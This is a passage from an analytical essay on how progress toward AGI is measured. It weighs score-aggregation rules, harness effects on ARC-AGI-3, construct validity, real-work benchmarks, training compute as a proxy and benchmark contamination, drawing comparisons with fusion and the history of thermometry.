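DeepMind's 2023 framework, Levels of AGI, is more careful. It compares machines with skilled people, rates them for both performance and generality, and uses a separate scale for how independently they act. Its "competent" level begins at the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. But percentiles only rank people, so they don't measure how much people differ in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, going from the 50th percentile to the 90th takes about 1.3 standard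 deviations of skill, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes about 1.05. The superhuman level above these has no upper limit, so one can't say what fraction of the scale a "competent" system has covered.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, gives DeepMind's framework only partial marks for testability because the framework describes what future tests must be like but doesn't include a set that someone could run. The paper also credits the framework's levels with making it harder to move the goalposts, since a critic has to contest a particular level and can't just declare that the machine is or isn't AGI. This is a real advantage, and it requires only that the levels be ranked in order.

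The OECD rates AI separately on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, with five levels for each. A government could use these ratings to see where AI is weak. Adding them up to report that AI has reached, say, 27 levels out of 45 would be a mistake, because there is no common unit for comparing a level in language with a level in robotics.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI*, whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, comes closer to justifying a percentage. It uses the well-educated adult as its end point and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well.

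The paper turns the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each and divides each domain into narrower tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for picking up unstated rules.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
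| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Lasting learning from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
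| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another third came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where GPT-5 has full marks and later models can't gain any more points. The mathematical ability used to solve the cycle double cover conjecture would therefore add nothing to the score. This is deliberate, because the paper aims to measure the range of an educated adult's abilities, not the peaks of a specialist's. But the score can stay the same while the abilities that labs advertise most improve a great deal.

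*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by Hendrycks' co-author Adam Khoja and the writer Laura Hiscott (2025), turns the score into a distance by describing GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". Their analysis gives good reason to doubt that each point is an equal step. They sort the missing abilities by the kind of research each one needs, and expect ordinary engineering to deliver nearly all of them. The exception is long-term memory storage. Models stop learning when training ends, and Khoja and Hiscott think fixing this will take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Long-term memory storage accounts for 10 of the 43 missing points, and those 10 might take longer than the other 33 put together.

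The same article adds that a whole system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so by that standard it was zero percent of the way to AGI.

The equal weights are a choice as well. The theory describes how human abilities group together, but it doesn't establish that hearing matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does. The paper gives every domain 10 percent "to prioritize breadth" and states that other weightings could be reasonable. Two other weightings, neither of them absurd, would give the same model very different scores. GPT-5 would score 42 if memory storage made up a third of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally. It would score 68 if knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing together made up half of the total.

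The end point is also a problem because 100 percent, according to the paper, describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. Burnell and colleagues criticize frameworks of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. If a typical educated adult would score 90 on the battery, GPT-5's 57 would put it 63 percent of the way to that adult's score.

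Astra is missing from the table, as are the other models that followed GPT-5. In August 2026, the project's page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress toward AGI under this definition, but gave no figure. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the paper describes tasks and lets the grader choose the test questions. Two graders could therefore use different questions and get different totals. The 57 percent is the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and Astra's score will remain unknown until somebody publishes one.

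### What the averaging rule does

Adding up ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. A hypothetical system that scores 80 percent in nine domains and 5 percent in the tenth shows how much that matters. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so a very low score pulls the result down sharply because its reciprocal is very large. Another option is to use only the score from the weakest domain.

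| Rule | The system's score | If the weakest domain rises from 5 to 10 | If a strong domain rises from 80 to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Geometric mean | 60.6 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 32.0 | 47.1 | 32.1 |
| Weakest domain | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Depending on the rule used to combine its test scores, the same system can be 72.5 percent of the way to AGI, or about 61, or 32, or 5. The rule also determines how much each improvement counts as progress. Under the arithmetic mean, a lab gains half a point whether it improves the system's weakness or its strength. Under the harmonic mean, improving the weakness adds 15 points, while improving the strength adds a tenth of a point.

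The arithmetic mean is the wrong choice for AGI, according to Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Among people, someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on the others, so an average is a fair summary of a person. AI systems have much more uneven profiles. Fourati wants a score that stays high only if a system has "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every domain with no crippling gap. The proposal starts from a formula that contains all the rules in the table:

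AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* controls how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity it approaches the weakest score. Fourati doesn't pick one value, and instead averages the result over the whole range from −1 to 1:

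AGI(AUC) = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 percent to 7 percent, and GPT-5's from 58 percent to 24 percent. (The 58 comes from an earlier version of Hendrycks' paper.) Fourati also scores several newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but on a set of 17 other benchmarks, so those results can't be added to the table of ten domains.

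The objection to plain averaging is sound, but the 24 percent is much less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 scored zero in one domain, which would make its geometric and harmonic means zero too. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor, in effect one millionth of full marks, and GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16 percent. With a floor of 1 percent, the published domain scores give a geometric mean of about 39 percent, and the final measure rises from 24 to about 36 percent. No memory test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of one hundredth, so about 12 points of the result depend on a choice of floor that testing can't justify.

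Fourati's measure can also change sharply when a single score changes. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while Fourati's measure, calculated from the published domain scores, would more than double to about 54. Such a large increase would be right if being able to store memories transformed these systems. It might, but that is a prediction about how AI works, and using the formula means assuming it without testing it.

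Fourati offers some outside support for these scores. GPT-5's 24 percent is near its results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is near its 6 percent on a hard reasoning test. I would give these comparisons very little weight, because a percentage of puzzles and a percentage of human ability have no common unit, and one could just as easily find a benchmark on which GPT-5 scores 57 percent.

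A harder problem is that some people lack one ability entirely. A blind mathematician would score zero for visual processing and therefore zero, or close to it, overall under a strict rule, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on the ability and the task. Strict rules also get harsher as the list of abilities gets longer, so splitting one ability into five can lower a machine's score even if the machine hasn't changed. When Fourati applies a geometric mean to the narrower tasks within each domain, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60 percent to almost zero because the model scored zero on musical judgment, rhythm and distinguishing the sounds in words.

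Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and recommends publishing the plain average beside the stricter measure. Hendrycks and his colleagues go further and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores along with the total. They warn in their paper's limitations that a system with a total of 90 percent but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

### A profile in place of a total

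The framework DeepMind published in March 2026 gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and the executive functions people use to plan and to hold back impulses. They add two more, problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the basic faculties at once.

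Testers would first give a system a wide set of tasks for each faculty. The developers must never have seen these tasks, because if the answers were in the training data, correct responses would show only that the system remembers them. An independent party would check both the tasks and the results. Testers would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty.

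This supplies the comparison with humans that Hendrycks' score lacks, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give hearing relative to reasoning. It is also more informative, because a lab could act on a finding such as "above 95 percent of adults in reasoning and below 80 percent of them in learning," and a critic could check it.

The percentages are still ranks, so they have the same limit as DeepMind's earlier levels. Outperforming 40 percent of people at learning doesn't mean a system is 40 percent of the way to AGI. Deciding whether a system is an AGI also raises the problem of combining the abilities again. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median in all ten faculties and write that it can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for all ten together, because someone who is below the system in nine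 faculties may be far above it in the tenth. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median in all of them. They are related, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. Requiring a given level in all ten also means judging a system by its weakest faculty, which is the strictest rule in the table above.

So far the framework is a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to imaginary systems.

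### What the harness did to ARC-AGI-3

A change of harness can also look like progress toward the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model write notes to itself and carry them from move to move. It scored 99.9 percent with the "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes the record of a long game when space runs short.

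OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record reached 175,000 characters. The model could still see many of its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

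The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* raises a fair objection, because a claim about distance from the goal requires the same test conditions throughout. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the benchmark's own harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent in that harness, a gain of 55 points, and 99.9 percent with the adapter, which would make the gain 92 points. Changing the software around the model between measurements can therefore add nearly 40 points of apparent progress. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter doesn't play the games. It lets the model keep what it has already thought, as a person playing chess does.

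The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which seems the best answer. Even with the labels, a reader needs to know how much effort the model was allowed. In the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent depending on how long it was set to reason, and it did worse at the "low" setting than with reasoning switched off. In the adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent across all six settings.

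Hendrycks and DeepMind would probably disagree about the adapter. *A Definition of AGI* treats reliance on a long record of past text as a "capability contortion", a way of using working memory to compensate for missing long-term memory. DeepMind's Burnell and colleagues would test the system with whatever its maker built in. An AI with a very good system for filing past text might therefore score zero for memory storage under Hendrycks's framework and do well on memory under DeepMind's.

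It is also unclear what a score of 100 percent represents. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and based its human baseline on the median number of moves among those who completed each level, which excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3 percent is about 80 percent of that estimated average, compared with 38 percent of a perfect score.

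OpenAI's launch post describes Astra as saturating ARC-AGI-3, meaning that almost no room for improvement remains. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a saturated score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals and behave the same way every time, unlike many real situations. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A few kinds of puzzle can show that a system falls short of this standard, but not that it meets it.

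ARC Prize also intends to keep changing its target. Each benchmark in the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and when models close one gap, the organisation builds a test around another. It is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it means nobody can say what share of the total distance ARC-AGI-3 covered.

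### Fusion, where physics sets the threshold

Nuclear fusion is another long research effort whose leaders like to announce how close they are, but its finishing line comes from physics. In a fusion reactor, light atomic nuclei join together and release energy. The fuel has to be hot enough and dense enough, and it has to hold its heat for long enough. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how these requirements fit together, by asking when the fuel would produce at least as much energy as it lost. For the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, and at the best temperatures, the answer is a minimum value for the "triple product":

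density × temperature × confinement time ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Confinement time is how long the fuel keeps its heat, and a keV is a unit of temperature equivalent to about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. Density and time are at least as different as hearing and reasoning, but nobody had to choose how to weigh them, because the energy balance requires multiplying them. It also determines exactly how far one quantity can compensate for another. Within limits, a reactor with a tenth of the density can make up for it by holding its heat ten times as long. AGI research has no equation for how much additional reasoning ability would compensate for a given shortfall in memory.

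Even here, the same threshold and measurements can give very different percentages. Suppose a field began at 1/100,000 of the required triple product and has now reached 1/10. By division, it is 10 percent of the way. But improvements to a machine usually multiply its performance, and the field has completed four of the five tenfold improvements it needs, so researchers could just as truthfully say they are 80 percent of the way.

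"Breakeven" was also ambiguous. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The energy gain, output divided by input, was about 1.5 if the input is the laser light, but about 0.01 if it is the roughly 300 megajoules the lasers drew from the electricity grid. Newspapers around the world reported that fusion had produced more energy than it used, which was true only by the first measure.

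By another measure, the facility had broken even long before. In late 2013, the fuel released more energy than had reached it, though this was less than 1 percent of the energy the lasers had fired. In August 2021, a shot met Lawson's criterion for ignition but released only about 70 percent of the laser energy. The laboratory could have claimed success in any of those years, but no one can yet run a power station this way.

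The physicists disagreed about which energy input to use as the denominator. They agreed on the energies themselves, so a sceptic could quickly calculate a different ratio from the published figures. The reported "80 percent" of the path to AGI came with no quantities from which anyone could recalculate it.

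## Checking that the tests track the goal

Fusion researchers argued about which energy to divide by, but nobody doubted that their instruments measured energy. AI testers can't observe a model's reasoning ability directly, so they count right answers to some questions and infer the ability from the count. That inference can be poor even when the count is accurate. Whether it is sound is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which they couldn't observe directly either, and Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave it its classic form in 1955.

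### Four checks on a test

If a lab offers a high score on a mathematics benchmark as evidence that its model can reason, an assessor can begin by checking what the questions cover. School word problems need some reasoning, but none about conflicting evidence or other people's motives. Some gaps are harder to spot. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

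The score should also agree with other tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) splits this into two requirements. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should tend to do well on the others, which is convergent validity. The mathematics benchmarks should also be distinguishable from tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, where "latent" means that nobody observes the ability itself:

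score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = λⱼ × θᵢ + errorᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, and λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability. Researchers have only the scores and estimate the ability from what the scores have in common. This works if the errors are unrelated. If the answers to three benchmarks leaked into the same training data, all three scores would rise together and inflate the estimated ability. Convergence is also easy to find among language models because newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so the discriminant half is usually more informative.

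The two remaining checks are whether the score predicts performance outside the test, and whether it remains meaningful once developers train for the test. Few benchmark papers do well on all four checks. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark.

| Check | What an assessor looks for | What Bean and colleagues found |
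|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions that sample the whole ability | At least 27 percent took some questions from whatever data was easy to get |
| Agreement | Scores that move with tests of the same ability, and less with tests of others | 35.2 percent compared their benchmark with similar ones |
| Prediction | Success outside the test | 31.2 percent made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and under 10 percent used complete real-world tasks |
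| Resistance to training | Scores that hold up on new questions | 38.2 percent reused earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may already have seen |

Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent used statistics to compare models, so in most cases a reader couldn't tell whether one model's lead over another was real or due to chance. Just over half gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

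The review shows that publication at a good conference is weak evidence of a benchmark's validity. It doesn't show that half of the tests are bad, because its figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without going through a conference, and its coverage ends before the tests that labs now quote most came out.

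Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. Its makers wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and stated what they were for. But models did significantly worse when other researchers gave them new questions of the same kind, so some of the rise in scores over the years probably came from familiarity with the original questions. GSM8K's makers also offered it as a probe of "informal reasoning ability", which is broader than grade-school mathematics. A test can measure a narrow ability well without being a good measure of a broader one, so an assessor has to check validity again each time someone uses a score to support a new claim.

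### How people measured temperature before they understood it

The history of the thermometer is a good reason to think that researchers can measure progress toward AGI before anyone works out what intelligence is. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang describes a circular problem that early researchers faced. They wanted to know whether mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. To find out, they needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer they could already trust.

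They got out of the circle in rounds:

1. People could feel that some things were hotter than others. The first instruments, glass tubes in which a fluid rose and fell beside no numbers at all, agreed with touch often enough to earn some trust. Then they corrected touch. A hand that has been in ice water and a hand that has been in hot water disagree about the same bowl of lukewarm water, while the tube gives one reading.
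2. To get numbers, researchers needed fixed points, and boiling water turned out to be less fixed than they had assumed. Jean-André De Luc found that water with the air removed could get much hotter than usual before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water, which was steadier.
3. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass drifted apart by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities hardly differed. Regnault could therefore prefer air without knowing the true temperature and without relying on a theory of heat.
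4. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through the new theory of thermodynamics, and he and James Joule used experiments to work out how far a gas thermometer departs from it. The departures were small.

Chang calls this "epistemic iteration". In each round, people use a standard they know is imperfect to build a better one, which can then correct the first. By the time Thomson gave his definition, people had been measuring temperature usefully for well over a century.

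AI researchers have been through at least one such round. Many once took skill at chess as a sign of general reasoning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing except play chess, so researchers stopped treating chess as such a sign and looked for tests that a specialised program couldn't pass. Regnault's method also applies to AI. An assessor doesn't need a theory of intelligence to give a model two versions of the same test and see whether the scores match. The ARC-AGI-3 results fail this check badly, since a change of harness moved a score by almost 40 points.

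The parallel is weaker in other places. Two objects left in contact reach the same temperature, which is a good reason to think that temperature is one quantity. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that general intelligence is one quantity in machines, and AI research has no equivalent of thermodynamics for working out how large the corrections should be. Chang's history shows that the rounds can converge but doesn't guarantee that they will.

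A bigger worry is that the same test may measure different things in people and in machines. In the winter of 1734–35, the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded −120 °F at Yeniseisk in Siberia, but it wasn't that cold. Mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks as it freezes, so the column kept falling after it had stopped measuring temperature. The problem wasn't apparent from the reading itself.

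Exams are calibrated on people and may not work as well for models. A model may pass a law exam by recalling text that no person could remember, so its pass, unlike a person's, is weak evidence that it can advise a client. Comparing its score with a human average doesn't help, because the model and the people may have reached their scores in different ways. A better test would be one that wasn't calibrated on people, and the obvious candidate is finished work. For example, a client can check a floor plan regardless of how the architect thinks.

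### Paid work as a test

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is built around this idea. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An AI agent attempts each project, and human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

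In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or about six of the 240 projects. By the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about 99 projects, against roughly 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score of 41.3 percent by about six points either way, which is far less than the rise of nearly 39 points in 13 months.

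This is strong evidence that AI systems can now do paid work they couldn't do a year ago. But some of the gain up to the summer may be due to the better agent software that the Center for AI Safety paired with the newer models.

Many of the index's listed fields are design and media work, and every project ends in something an evaluator can open and inspect. This leaves out most of what teachers and managers do. It is also unclear what score a person would get. If a second, equally good professional redid every project, and the evaluators never called a tie, the second professional would "automate" about half of them. So 100 percent is not the human level, and Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent may be closer to it than it sounds. Still, a client who uses Fable 5.2 doesn't know beforehand which projects will be among the 59 percent that fall short.

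Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests AI on work closer to a real job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, its researcher Anson Ho proposed picking tasks that people do regularly at work and periodically checking how well AI does them. AI failed all the tasks he chose. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version with five categories of task, including graphic design and research planning. The model has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff grade the result against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

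In that October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. A month later, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

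The failures are more informative than the average scores. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. A researcher who did this would have completed most of the steps correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements first.

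Epoch's result has its own bias. The group removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense if the purpose is to find out what models still can't do. But if testers remove each task that a model masters, "no model meets the standard on any task" is partly a result of how they selected the tasks. An assessor who wants to measure progress should also ask for the retired tasks. The study also covers a single organisation whose staff research AI, and their tasks are a small and unusual sample of human work.

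In the same month, Fable 5.2 matched or beat the professional on 41.3 percent of the projects in one study and met the standard on none of the tasks in the other. Both results can be right, because a freelance project is self-contained and comes with a brief, while much of an Epoch employee's job is judging which of several findings matters. The model seems able to complete many such projects but not yet able to take over that judgment. This conclusion is more useful than either number alone, and reaching it took two tests with different weaknesses.

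### Training compute, a proxy that stopped working

Testing models on real work is slow and expensive, and for years many people used a much cheaper proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It was useful because larger training runs had reliably produced better models, the unit was the same for everyone, and outsiders could estimate the figure from a company's chips. Regulators liked it because a company knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

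In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that undermine this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a statement by the company's chief science officer that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The original post, Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), adds that many used "considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by practising tasks and getting feedback.

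Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish covered in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). He said much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, so compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, and a rule based only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower, even though McCandlish expects it to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors'.

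Compute failed as a measure of capability in two ways. First, labs keep the real figures secret, so the public was using estimates, and the estimates were too high. Second, compute is an input, so it doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a model trained with the same compute reaches a level of capability that used to require twice as much.

The failure is only partial. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10²⁶. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. A company with very little of it probably can't reach the frontier. But someone who says "we used ten times the compute, so we are much closer to AGI" now has to show what the extra compute improved.

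### Goodhart's law and contaminated tests

Compute became a misleading measure without anyone trying to manipulate it. Test scores carry an additional risk because labs want them to go up. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Nobody trains the mercury in a thermometer to give higher readings, which may be the deepest difference between measuring temperature and measuring AI.

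A lab can raise a test score by improving the ability the test is meant to measure, or by improving whatever else it rewards, such as familiarity with its format. The second approach isn't worth the effort until people care about the score, but it is often the easier one once customers and investors use the score to compare companies.

The crudest case is contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or something very like them. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen to developers who act in good faith, because popular tests get copied all over the internet. They also describe a subtler version. Suppose a lab tries a hundred changes to its training method and keeps the five that raise the score on a well-known benchmark. The lab has then selected methods that suit that benchmark, even though no questions leaked.

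Kaplan expects something similar if labs adopt a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research") summarises the objections that a lab could shift its figure by changing the training mix or the format of the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Models already rank differently on loss and overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss than OpenAI's o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

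The data company Mercor has published results that outsiders can use to look for these effects. GDPval is a public benchmark of office and professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor wrote an extended version, whose tasks it has kept private. The table shows scores on both.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
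| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |

The drops alone prove little, because the new tasks may simply be harder. But harder tasks should leave the models in roughly the same order, and Fable 5 went from last on the public tasks to first on the private ones. The natural explanation is that the other four models had adapted more to the public version, whether or not anyone intended it. The evidence is limited because it covers only five models, and Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits when public tests look unreliable. Even so, a buyer relying on the public scores would have ranked last the model that did best on the private tasks.

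An assessor without private tasks can look for other signs:

- The model does much better on questions published before its training data was collected than on similar questions published afterwards.
- Its score falls when someone rewords the questions or changes the numbers. A person who understood the originals would hardly notice.
- It gains a lot on one famous benchmark and very little on less famous tests of the same ability.
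- It can complete a question from the first few words, or reproduce the "canary string", a random code that some test makers put in their files so that they can tell later whether a model has seen them.
- The company quotes a score on public practice tasks as though it were the score on the benchmark, as happened with the 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

Each of these signs, except perhaps the canary string, can have an innocent explanation, such as later questions being harder. Two or three together are a good reason to discount the score until someone has run a fresh test.

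### One broad index or several separate measures

Any single test can go wrong, so one answer is to combine many. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page describes a single scale, built from many benchmarks, for comparing models over time. In an index like this, the quirks of different benchmarks partly cancel out, and a lab that trains for one test gains little overall. New tests can also replace old ones that have become too easy while the scale stays the same.

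The index loses detail. Lee breaks it down for two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The claim that Astra is the more capable model is therefore true of the overall score but false for a programmer.

Combining tests also doesn't remove errors that they share. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, and Hong and colleagues give this as one reason why scores overstate how useful models are at work. Averaging fifty such tests measures performance on these tasks very precisely, but it still leaves out work that a computer can't grade. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own staff tasks.

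Separate measures reveal such gaps, and they seem the better choice for claims about AGI, provided they are independent of each other. Two benchmarks with the same question writers, format and automatic grader are closer to one benchmark given twice. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's staff tasks are a better pair because they differ in work, graders and standards. Fable 5.2 scores well ahead of OpenAI's models on both, though the index tested the earlier version of Astra. Among Anthropic's own models, the order is different on a third measure. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 still has a slight edge over Fable 5.2 on a version of GDPval in which a judge rates the finished work, although Fable scores about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Two possible explanations are worth testing: the judge may reward polish, or the tasks may be short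 enough for Opus, the smaller model, to do just as well.

Makers of work benchmarks also have to avoid choosing tasks for their difficulty. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, which covers the work of bankers, consultants and lawyers, used language models to make the tasks harder, and that nobody knows how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. Evaluators will also keep needing new measures, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

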